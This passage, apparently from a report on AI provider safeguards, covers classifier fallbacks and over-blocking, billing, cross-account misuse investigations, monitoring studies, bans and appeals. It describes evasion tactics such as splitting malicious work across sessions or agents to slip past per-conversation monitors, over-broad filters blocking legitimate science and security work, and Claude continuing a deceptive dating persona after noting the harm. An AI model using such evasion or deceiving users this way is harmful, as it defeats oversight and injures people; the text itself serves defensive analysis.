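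Fallbacks also add delay. If Anthropic's filter blocks a request before the answer starts, the user waits for both the failed attempt and the second model. To avoid repeating this delay, Anthropic's API records which model answered and sends later requests in the same conversation straight to it for about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. As a result, harmless follow-up questions also go to the weaker model.

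Neither company says how many seconds these waits last. Cunningham and colleagues compare their four designs on computing, refusals and resistance to attack, but not on delay. It is therefore hard to tell how much the newest filters slow an ordinary answer. The probe should add very little delay. The second check could add more, but only for the 5.5% of exchanges that reach it.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

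Most blocks are wrong when dangerous requests are rare, as in the earlier example of 100,000 requests. Suppose that 10 out of 10 million exchanges are dangerous and the filter catches all 10. If it blocks 0.05% of exchanges, or 5,000, then 4,990 of those blocks stop harmless exchanges and only 1 in 500 is correct.

The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on how many exchanges are dangerous, which nobody knows precisely. If 100 were dangerous instead of 10, 1 block in 50 would be correct. The share would be lower if the filter missed some of them.

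These odds may still be acceptable. If each wrong block wastes two minutes of someone's time, the 4,990 wrong blocks waste about 166 hours. Stopping 10 serious attempts to make a weapon would easily justify that loss. But a single block is very weak evidence that a user meant harm, which matters when a provider decides whom to ban. OpenAI tells users that a notice about extra checks does not by itself mean they have broken its rules.

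Blocks are also spread unevenly across users. Suppose one exchange in 100 concerns biology or chemistry, and all 5,000 blocks fall on those subjects. The filter then blocks 5% of those exchanges, so a chemist might be blocked every day while a novelist never is. Cunningham and colleagues found a hint of this in their tests, where the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

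### The broad filter on Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology blocked, but Anthropic reported that the model's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% for the earlier filter.

Outside testers found that the effect varied widely by subject. The newsletter The Batch collected their results in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, found that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity.

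Vals AI also scored Fable 5 in two ways, first with the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and then with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 got 93% with Opus 4.8's help and 56% with refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered its score by only about 0.2 percentage points. Scientists choosing a model therefore need to take the filter into account, though people choosing one for general office work could safely ignore it.

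The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. In some cases, it switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for those the filter diverted. Some of the gap may come from differences between the tasks.

Benchmark questions are useful for finding false positives because they are harmless. But they contain far more advanced science than ordinary traffic, and the testers ran them before Anthropic revised its filters.

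### Narrowing the biology filter

The August revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the revision.

The improvement mainly helped people with everyday questions. Fable 5 could now help a patient interpret lab results, explain biology to a student or support a doctor with clinical work. Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use research, meaning work that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

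Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't give the share it missed. The 85% figure therefore shows how much more convenient Fable 5 became, but not whether the narrower classifier was as safe as the old one.

In September, Anthropic's safeguards still lowered scores in its own tests. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, the company reported 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. Opus 4.8 completed the tasks that Fable 5.1's hacking filter stopped, so the gap might have been wider without this fallback.

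### Biologists, security staff and developers

The filter most obviously hinders professional biologists. Vetted access programs help some of them, but others have to use a weaker model for their main work. The filter can also interrupt work unrelated to biology. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 fell back at the start of nearly every session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It did so even when he typed only "hello!", according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. This is one user's account, and a stored file or something else he hadn't typed could have triggered the filter.

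Security staff face a similar problem because defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques. In July, Anthropic explained how Fable 5's filter treated different kinds of security work:

- It aimed to block authorized break-in tests, bug bounty hunting and the writing of exploits, even though these are part of many defenders' jobs.
- It blocked a large share of lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems, as part of its safety margin.
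- It was not supposed to block debugging, log analysis or the installation of security updates, but sometimes did so by mistake.

A defender responding to an attack could therefore get help reading the logs but not reproducing the break-in. Fable 5.1 still sends requests for penetration testing and exploit writing to Opus models.

Safeguards that a provider adds in a hurry can disrupt ordinary programmers' work. In late June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. The extra protection was probably small, since weaker models could do the same as Fable 5 in that case.

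API customers have to keep their products working when a filter intervenes. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that developers can't turn on fallbacks for a whole account with a single switch. If the gardening company adds a fallback to its main chat screen but not to the "try again" button, users who press that button can still get a refusal. A product that runs several agents also needs a fallback for each one.

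Some fixes require customers to change what their products do. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic advised developers to simplify complicated instructions and to avoid biology where their products didn't need it. The advice about biology doesn't help developers of medical apps, which have to cover the subject.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that if an organization doesn't send a code for each end user, one user's suspicious requests may temporarily cut off access for the whole organization. OpenAI expects the checks to affect only a small part of its traffic, but acknowledges that they may sometimes flag legitimate security work.

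Providers also lose revenue when filters drive customers away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) calls the interventions a major source of criticism among developers. Perla's business benefits when customers use several models, but his account fits Anthropic's admission in June that many users had complained about overly broad safeguards.

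### Who pays for a blocked request

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it didn't charge for requests that its filter blocked before the answer started, and it didn't count them against the customer's rate limits. By September it had begun charging for requests blocked at that stage in three categories: biology, the development of advanced language models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Requests blocked at that stage for hacking are still free, but all blocked requests now count against the rate limits.

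Suppose a customer sends Fable 5 a 20,000-token request with nothing cached. Input costs $10 per million tokens and output $50.

| What happens | Charge for Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| The filter blocks a hacking request before the answer starts | Nothing |
| The filter blocks a biology request before the answer starts | $0.20 |
| The filter stops either answer after 1,000 tokens | $0.25 |

If another model then answers, the customer pays for that answer too. Switching can also be expensive in a long conversation, because each model has its own cache. Under the June terms described by Bricken and colleagues, storing a conversation in a new cache cost 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, while reading from an existing cache cost a tenth of it. Anthropic offers a credit so that customers pay the lower price after a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the company's own fallback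 system applies the credit automatically, but developers who write their own system have to claim it. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, doesn't come with this credit.

Anthropic says it charges for some early blocks to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose the three categories because it finds few false positives in them, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A filter with a low false-positive rate can still block mostly harmless requests. In the example of 10 million exchanges, the filter blocks only 0.05% of harmless exchanges, yet 499 out of 500 blocks are wrong.

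Anthropic also intends its biology filter to catch dual-use research. If the filter blocks a virologist who is developing a vaccine, it is working as designed, so Anthropic might not count this as a false positive. The virologist can still pay for the refusal and then for a weaker model's answer.

The charge probably does little to stop a determined attacker. In the earlier example about rate limits, an attacker needed 6,930 attempts for an even chance of success. Those attempts would cost about $69 at 1,000 tokens per request, or about $1,400 at 20,000 tokens. If the attacker used a stolen key, the key's owner would be charged instead.

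The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns users of its testing software that the software's cost estimates leave out early blocks. The real bill is therefore higher than the estimate in the three categories where Anthropic charges for these blocks.

API customers also have to plan for capacity. If a fallback model has reached its own rate limit, Anthropic returns the original refusal. A medical app whose requests are often blocked therefore needs spare capacity on two models.

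### Releasing early or waiting

Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

Early release served most users well, since few sessions triggered the filters. Biologists were not much worse off than under a delay, because an older model would have answered their biology questions either way. They could still use Fable 5 for programming or writing, at least when the filter didn't mistake that work for biology. Complaints from users also helped Anthropic find mistakes.

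But a provider can learn how often a new filter makes mistakes before releasing a model, by testing the filter silently on an existing model's traffic, as Anthropic did with its 2026 classifiers. Delaying the release also gives the provider more time to find weaknesses before attackers can use the model. Once a model is earning money, the provider has less incentive to fix a filter that troubles only a small group of customers. Anthropic did narrow the biology filter within two months, though professional researchers still needed special access.

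Providers can also release a model in stages, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex to paying ChatGPT users in February but initially held back full API access, which would have let people automate the model at scale. The restriction protected against large automated attacks without blocking whole subjects, but it also shut out developers whose products had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before releasing GPT-6 Astra and planned to give only a group of testers the most advanced hacking abilities at first.

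The case for early release is strongest when people can easily avoid the blocked subject. Most of Fable 5's users could work for months without asking about virology. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary work, because a programmer fixing a bug may need to discuss the same flaw that an attacker would exploit. A few more weeks of testing would be easier to justify for a filter that regularly interrupts programming, especially if security teams could use the model while everyone else waited.

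## Finding misuse across many conversations

Filters check one exchange or conversation at a time, but some misuse becomes visible only when someone compares many conversations. In one case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to request price quotes, look up suppliers and draft tender documents. Most requests looked like routine office work, but together they revealed a scheme to bring European goods to Russia through China and Hong Kong, apparently for defense customers.

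### Why one exchange can look harmless

Some people divide a forbidden project into innocent-looking tasks. When an Iranian user asked for plainly malicious code, Claude refused nine times out of ten. Anthropic found its safeguards less reliable once the user split the project into small web-development tasks across later sessions.

In other cases, the harm comes from combining many ordinary requests. Anyone might ask a model to rewrite a news story. A French advertising agency had Claude do this for about 70 fake news sites, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different readers.

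In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) measured how much dividing a task helps an attacker. They built an AI system that split hacking exercises among several agents, each with a separate conversation and only a fragment of the task. A monitor that scored one conversation at a time caught nearly every attack within a single conversation, but only about 20% of the divided attacks.

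### How an investigation works

An investigation usually begins with an automated alert or an outside tip. Anthropic itself found seven of the nine influence operations in its September report. It learned of one of the others from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and of the other from OpenAI, which had noticed a repeat offender on its own platform.

Investigators then look for other accounts that the same people control. These accounts might share a payment card, an internet address or a block of text in their prompts. The people running them try to avoid such links. Alibaba's distillation campaign, for example, used virtual payment cards, which can give each account a different card number. But people who hide one link often leave another. Anthropic connected the 70 fake news sites to a single Claude account because they all ran on the same web-hosting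 setup.

A link between accounts can also mislead. Two surveillance operations by Chinese security agencies used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, but many of the VPN's other customers may have used it too. Even accounts that belong to one group may have different uses. Anthropic tied nine accounts to the Russian group that built software for attack drones, and the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

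Next, someone has to read some of the conversations, if the provider has kept them. Large operations produce too many to read in full, so investigators take samples. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company focuses on patterns of behavior rather than isolated exchanges.

The conversations often help providers work out who is behind the accounts, which is called attribution. Iranian propagandists reached Claude through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers, but named their institutions and roles in their prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a worker in a Cambodian romance scam who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

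Other clues are weaker. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who wrote in simplified Chinese and used the vocabulary of China's public security system. OpenAI concluded that they were probably serving the Communist Party's interests, but it could not establish which institution they worked for. One account in the network had also posted images used in an earlier Chinese operation, but OpenAI considered this too little to prove a connection.

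Finally, the provider usually bans the accounts, shares identifying details with other companies or the authorities, and builds new detectors. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to run a program that always requested 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic has built detectors for that operation's habits, so it may recognize the person's next account, but only if those habits haven't changed.

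### A network of dating apps

In April 2026 Anthropic investigated an app studio in China that had built more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised its service as fully human, but Claude played about three in four of the people users saw. Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people.

Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, an average of 36 a day for each persona. That rate would not be unusual for a real person on a dating app.

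The apps matched users in the United States with attractive strangers and made money by selling them coins to keep writing once they had used up their allowance of messages. The studio's software faked likes and profile visits, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

The studio also recruited real people, mainly to reassure users who had doubts. These workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which Claude could not do. Another company's model suggested three replies to each message, and the worker tapped one.

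Anthropic found that the system prompt read like one for an ordinary role-play or companion app. The prompt told the persona never to reveal that it was automated. This instruction didn't prove fraud, because a legitimate app could also tell a character to stay in role and disclose the AI in a notice on the screen. The fraud depended on facts outside the conversation, namely that users believed they had met a person and were paying to keep talking.

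Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, it mentioned the harm in its written reasoning but continued, including some in which the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. A model trained to refuse whenever it suspected deception might have stopped some of these conversations, but it would also have refused many people who knowingly chat with fictional characters.

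The accounts were easier to recognize as suspicious than the conversations. Most belonged to Chinese relay networks, and the studio used many throwaway organizations as well as its employees' own accounts. Some of the studio's traffic passed through a single proxy server in the United States. Anthropic does not say which clue it found first. It does say that its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts on these networks, so those checks may have caught the studio's accounts before anyone read a message.

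The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, which probably helped investigators understand the business. Developer documents showed that the apps hid some features while Apple and Google were reviewing them. Anthropic banned the accounts, gave the two companies details of the apps, and alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. It has not estimated how much the 25,000 people spent.

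### The Cambodian scam network

OpenAI's investigation of a scam network in Cambodia began with a lead from WhatsApp. The two companies see different parts of a scam. A messaging service can detect an account that contacts many strangers, or receive complaints from those strangers, while OpenAI can see the scammers drafting and translating their messages.

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the network ran several kinds of fraud at once. Some members built trust through fake romances and then recommended investing in cryptocurrency or gold. Others posed as gambling companies with bonuses to pay out, or as police officers collecting fines for serious crimes.

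Translating an affectionate message is harmless on its own, but the same network also produced forged passports, legal notices and stock-purchase confirmations, which made the purpose of the messages much clearer.

The investigation also found signs of human trafficking. Users kept records of workers' debts, wage deductions and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. Some of the people typing the messages may therefore have been trafficking victims whom the operators forced to work, but OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances. It banned the accounts and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

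The scammers' messages suggested they had contacted hundreds of people, some of whom lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not verify this, and workers in such an operation have reason to exaggerate their results to their supervisors. WhatsApp, banks or the victims could measure the losses better.

### Publishing the results

By October 2026, OpenAI had been publishing accounts of such cases for two and a half years, according to its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Anthropic published three threat reports in 2025 before its long report in September 2026. These reports typically explain who was behind an operation, how it worked and what it achieved. Many also list web domains and other identifying details so other companies can search for the same group.

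Both companies rate the audience of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. Anthropic put a batch of Kenyan political tweets in category one because they stayed within a small network on one platform. It put a Russian operation in the Central African Republic in category four because a radio station broadcast its material every day.

An AI company can catch a campaign while the operators are still preparing it, but it can't track the material once they publish it elsewhere, so investigators also have to search the open web. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-written social media posts led to a supposed think tank in Israel. OpenAI's models had not written the articles on its website. Investigators checked 36 of them and found that the site had copied 34 from elsewhere. Another article called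 Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian, which suggested that someone had run the text through a translation program.

A second Russian operation, which OpenAI exposed in October, set up a fake research center that hired people in Latin America. Much of what the center published was these hires' own original research, and they apparently did not know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). In both cases, ChatGPT's logs contained only a small part of the operation.

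These reports don't show how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable or new, and it says they aren't typical.

### Searching with software

Investigators can't compare millions of conversations by hand. Brown and colleagues designed a monitor that does it automatically:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
2. Software converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar conversations from any account.
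3. When a group has collected enough suspicious material, a language model reads the worst examples together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

Suppose an ordinary monitor raises an alarm at a score of 0.8, and five related conversations from different accounts each score 0.45, so none would trigger the alarm alone. If the new monitor examines any group whose highest scores add up to at least 2, it would examine these five because their scores total 2.25.

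Brown and colleagues hid their divided attacks in simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The new monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. At the same error rate, the ordinary monitor caught 55%. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for 99% of requests.

This is a real improvement, but the error rate is far too high for a large provider. At 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly flag 147,000 of every 10 million harmless conversations. Its advantage also shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, and that share is probably much larger in real traffic than in the experiment. A provider could set a stricter threshold and use the monitor to choose which groups of accounts to investigate, rather than to block anyone automatically.

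Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. They found weaknesses, which the researchers used to improve it. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop one tend to try similar versions from several accounts.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers selected accounts with enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack techniques. They summarized each account's activity, matched it to the catalog and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100.

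The score adds the threat posed by the user, Claude's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the score zero. Someone who had written working malware but not yet attacked anyone could then appear to pose no risk. Adding the factors gives such a case a score above zero. The score indicates how much attention a case deserves rather than how likely an attack is to succeed.

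| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Used Claude to develop malware | 560 accounts (67.3%) |
| Used Claude to move through a network after breaking in | 54 accounts (6.5%) |
| Misused Claude Code | 80% |
| Medium risk or higher, first six months | 33.5% |
| Medium risk or higher, second six months | 56.1% |

In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), accounts that used Claude to move through a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The number of techniques an account used was a poor indicator of how dangerous it was. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. The only attacker the report mentions with a score of 100, a state-sponsored espionage group, used 30, no more than many medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software that let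 Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. Detecting this requires tracking the sequence of actions.

The study's sample leaves out attackers whom Anthropic never noticed, and probably many who left few traces. It also covers only some of the accounts that Anthropic banned, so it can't show what share of users or of banned accounts did any of these things. Coding sessions may leave more detailed evidence than chats do, so the figure for Claude Code doesn't show that coding tools attract more misuse.

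Guru and colleagues also state that the number of attackers using AI is growing. Their figures show that the mix of accounts changed, but not how many accounts there were in each half of the year.

The rise in risk from 33.5% to 56.1% is harder to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The scores also draw on Anthropic's safety classifiers, so changes to the classifiers could have affected the scores. A change in the accounts' behavior fits a real increase, as searching for user accounts inside a victim's network became more common and phishing became less common. But that change might also reflect Anthropic getting better at spotting activity inside networks.

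Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers and probes to detect the techniques common among high-scoring accounts. This should help it find similar attackers, though it may do little against those the sample missed.

### How long operations lasted

The companies rarely publish enough dates to show how quickly they detect misuse. The table collects what they disclose about several operations from 2026.

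| Operation | How long it used the model |
|---|---|
| Extortionist with a stolen API key | About three weeks |
| Hacktivist with several stolen keys | A month |
| Bird flu researcher in an unsupported region | Several weeks |
| Relay that served a poxvirus researcher | A matter of days |
| Russian team building drone software | From mid-May to August at the latest |
| Russian espionage group | Not disclosed |
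| Cambodian scam network | Not disclosed |

These periods don't measure how long detection took. For example, Anthropic does not say whether it or the key's owner cut off the extortionist. Stolen keys are especially hard to spot because the attacker's requests mix with the owner's. The hacktivist rotated between several keys for this reason.

Even so, three weeks is a long time when attacks move this quickly. One of the extortionist's associates went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The extortionist used the stolen key to break into a French retail chain and probe another company. During the hacktivist's campaign, at least 14 of 42 targets suffered a break-in.

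The most worrying gap in the table is in the Russian espionage case, where Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign and no date for the ban. Anthropic's evidence fits earlier public reports on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It took email from at least eight organizations and more than 300,000 national identity records in North Africa. The group spent several days studying one stolen drone vision system, so the campaign probably lasted weeks or longer.

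Providers can also detect misuse too late, after the event it was meant to influence. A former editor at a Russian state outlet used Claude to produce news stories and spread false claims about Moldova's president before the election of September 28, 2025. Anthropic's report covers operations that the company disrupted from December onward, so the company apparently banned the editor's account at least two months after the vote.

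Anthropic caught some operations sooner. It banned a surveillance company's account while the product was still in a pilot, and found no evidence that the company had reached the later stages of spying on real targets. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic banned the accounts in the same month as the classifier's alert, but it does not say how long the researchers' platform had been using Claude before then.

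The table omits undetected operations, some of which may have lasted much longer. To compare providers' speed, outsiders would need the dates of the first violation, the first alert and the ban in each case. The time from violation to alert would show how well detection works, and the time from alert to ban would show how quickly investigators act.

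## Warning, banning and reporting users

When a classifier or an investigator finds a violation, the provider usually warns, restricts or bans the user. In a few kinds of cases, the provider also reports the user to a child-protection body or the police.

### From a warning to a ban

| Penalty | Effect on the user | When a provider might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Keeps full access | Anthropic believes someone's prompts break its usage policy |
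| Restriction | Loses a feature, or faces slower service or extra checks | OpenAI sees many suspicious requests about hacking |
| Identity check | Must show a government ID to continue | Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling Claude |
| Suspension | Loses access, perhaps only during a review | Anthropic notices unusual activity in an organization |
| Ban | Loses the account | The user keeps breaking the rules, or does something grave once |

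Providers don't always go through every step. OpenAI immediately bans anyone who uploads or asks for child sexual abuse material. Repetition matters more for lesser violations. Anthropic, for example, lists repeated breaches of its usage policy as grounds for a ban. Other bans are unrelated to what the user asked. Anthropic closes accounts opened from unsupported countries and accounts of users under 18, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026).

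Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account, so a company could get a warning because many of its users each broke a rule once.

Software must make most of these decisions. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. If one person could review 100 cases a day, Anthropic would need about 630 reviewers working every day just to confirm the bans. But when OpenAI's software flags an account for possible violence, human reviewers decide whether the user broke the rules and whether to tell the police.

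Users banned by Anthropic can appeal by logging in to the closed account and filling in a form. Anthropic's safeguards team can then investigate. Banned users can still delete their accounts and export their data, though Anthropic may limit the export depending on the violation. Users who have only received a warning can dispute it by email.

### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and more than ten times as many in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

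| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

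The last column covers only people who appealed, so it doesn't show the share of all bans that were wrong. If everyone else deserved their ban, the 42,000 reversals in early 2026 would put that share at about 0.4%. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, it would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts.

The true error rate is probably below 10.6%, because an innocent customer has more reason to appeal than someone who registered a thousand fake accounts. But it could be well above 0.4%, because some innocent people never see the notice or don't think an appeal is worth the trouble, and reviewers can reject a valid appeal. The number of appeals per 100 bans doesn't measure error well either, since guilty users also appeal.

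Anthropic doesn't explain why bans rose nearly eightfold in six months. One possible cause is the fraudulent registration that Okta links to relay services. Anthropic has linked only tens of thousands of accounts to Chinese AI labs, too few to explain much of the rise on their own.

The appeal rate doesn't quite fit this explanation. If nearly all the additional bans had been of throwaway accounts, the number of appeals per 100 bans should have dropped, but it barely changed. Either many of the newly banned accounts belonged to real users, or the fraudsters appealed too, which is easy to automate.

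A change in what Anthropic counts could also explain the rise in bans. In mid-2025, Anthropic (2025) gave only usage policy violations as a reason for bans. By January, Anthropic (2026) had added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. But the figures for late 2025, when bans only doubled, already included that wording.

Anthropic may also have made more mistakes, since reversals rose about 25-fold, three times as fast as bans or appeals. More lenient reviewers could have caused that rise too. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that Anthropic began removing far more fake accounts, using software that also banned more genuine customers, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

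The next count may be higher still. Anthropic expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which describes the company's filing for a stock market listing. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules had brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, before it restricted them. Banning them therefore reduces revenue, and the company warned investors that some will return through replacement accounts.

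Other companies' figures don't show whether Anthropic bans users more readily than they do. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the number of government requests for user data (794 in the first half of 2026) and the number of the company's child safety reports. Google also publishes child safety figures but doesn't separate the cases that involve AI, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*.

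### Wrongful bans

On April 17, 2026, Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology company with more than 60 accounts. Employees lost their conversation histories and the connections between Claude and their other software. The notice cited an unspecified policy violation, and Belo could respond only through a web form. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic restored access after 15 hours and that the ban had apparently been a false positive. Belo's chief executive had complained publicly by then, so a company with a smaller audience might have waited longer.

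That month an employee of an agricultural technology company, posting as alpinisme in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, described a similar ban on about 70 people. Each received an email that looked like a personal suspension, and they realized that Anthropic had banned the whole company only after comparing notes. The employee wondered whether conversations about fertilizer had triggered the ban. They had heard nothing a day and a half after appealing.

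According to one employee, Anthropic had left the company's separate API account open and billed the company for it, but the administrators could no longer log in to see what they were paying for. If this is accurate, the ban did little for safety, since anyone in the company with an API key could still use Claude.

Individual customers have less leverage. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, Daniel describes losing a €220-a-month subscription in the middle of a coding session. He guesses that he was banned because of a file of instructions he was generating for Claude.

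OpenAI once mistakenly suspended a number of users because of a technical fault unrelated to their behavior. It then restored their accounts and had to sort out the effects on their subscriptions and credits.

Providers have a reason to ban whole organizations. The studio behind the fake dating profiles used many throwaway organizations, and banning one member of each would not have stopped it. But if a provider bans a genuine company for one user's violations, a single careless or resentful employee can stop everyone's work.

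A provider could tell the two apart better than Anthropic apparently did in April. If an established business has a payment history, the provider could at first suspend only the suspected user while an administrator investigates. It could also let administrators keep access to billing during a ban. Anthropic now shows users when it has put their organization on hold, and users in good standing can request a review with one click. This is an improvement on 70 separate forms if Anthropic responds to the request.

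It would also help if notices named the rule a user is suspected of breaking. Providers have some reason to be vague, because a precise explanation shows attackers what the detector looks for, but naming the rule reveals much less than describing the evidence. If Anthropic had told the agricultural company that it suspected work on explosives, the staff could at least have explained the fertilizer.

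Belo's chief executive concluded that a company should never rely on a single provider. A second provider would let some work continue if the first cut off access, but the company would have to pay for and maintain two sets of tools, and its conversation histories would stay with the first provider.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires some of these remedies. A company that stores users' content must give specific reasons when it suspends an account over that content, and must disclose whether it used automation. Larger online platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months after a decision, and can't use software alone to resolve them. Users can then take the dispute to an independent body.

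It is unclear how much this helps Claude's users. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of the Claude.ai service fall under the act. The duty to give reasons also concerns what users post or store, so it may not cover a ban for signing up from an unsupported country.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, although it doesn't require them to search for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police.

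Anthropic submitted 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. In 12,614 of them, an uploaded file matched the digital fingerprint of a known image. Another 2,018 came from a classifier designed to detect uncatalogued images, and 193 concerned other dangers to children, such as grooming or trafficking. Classifier results for new images are less certain than fingerprint matches, and a mistake could lead to a criminal investigation of an innocent parent.

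Anthropic had reported 613 pieces of content a year earlier and 5,005 in the six months between. It now counts reports instead of pieces, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. It also added classifiers during this time, but they can't explain most of the increase, since over 80% of the latest reports came from fingerprint matches.

OpenAI filed 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 75,027 in the same months of 2025 and 947 in those of 2024. The number of reports isn't the number of offenders, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user or image and sends additional reports when it learns more about a serious case, such as continuing abuse of a child. OpenAI's higher total doesn't show that its users are worse than Anthropic's, since OpenAI also reports written requests for such material, and the companies differ in size and in what their products do.

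### The Tumbler Ridge attacker

Providers have more discretion over threats of violence. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in British Columbia. Human reviewers confirmed a violation and considered telling the police. OpenAI banned her for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, but did not report her.

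Eight months later, on February 10, 2026, she killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge and then killed herself. The victims included five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government that OpenAI had not contacted the police because its reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning", which it required before doing so. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had also used a second account, which its system for recognizing banned users had missed.

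The ban closed one account but didn't stop her from using ChatGPT, and nobody outside the company learned that OpenAI had thought her dangerous enough to consider a referral.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa and threatened to legislate if it didn't change its practices quickly, The Logic reported. In the letter, O'Leary described these changes and commitments:

- OpenAI no longer expects a user to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack before it considers a referral.
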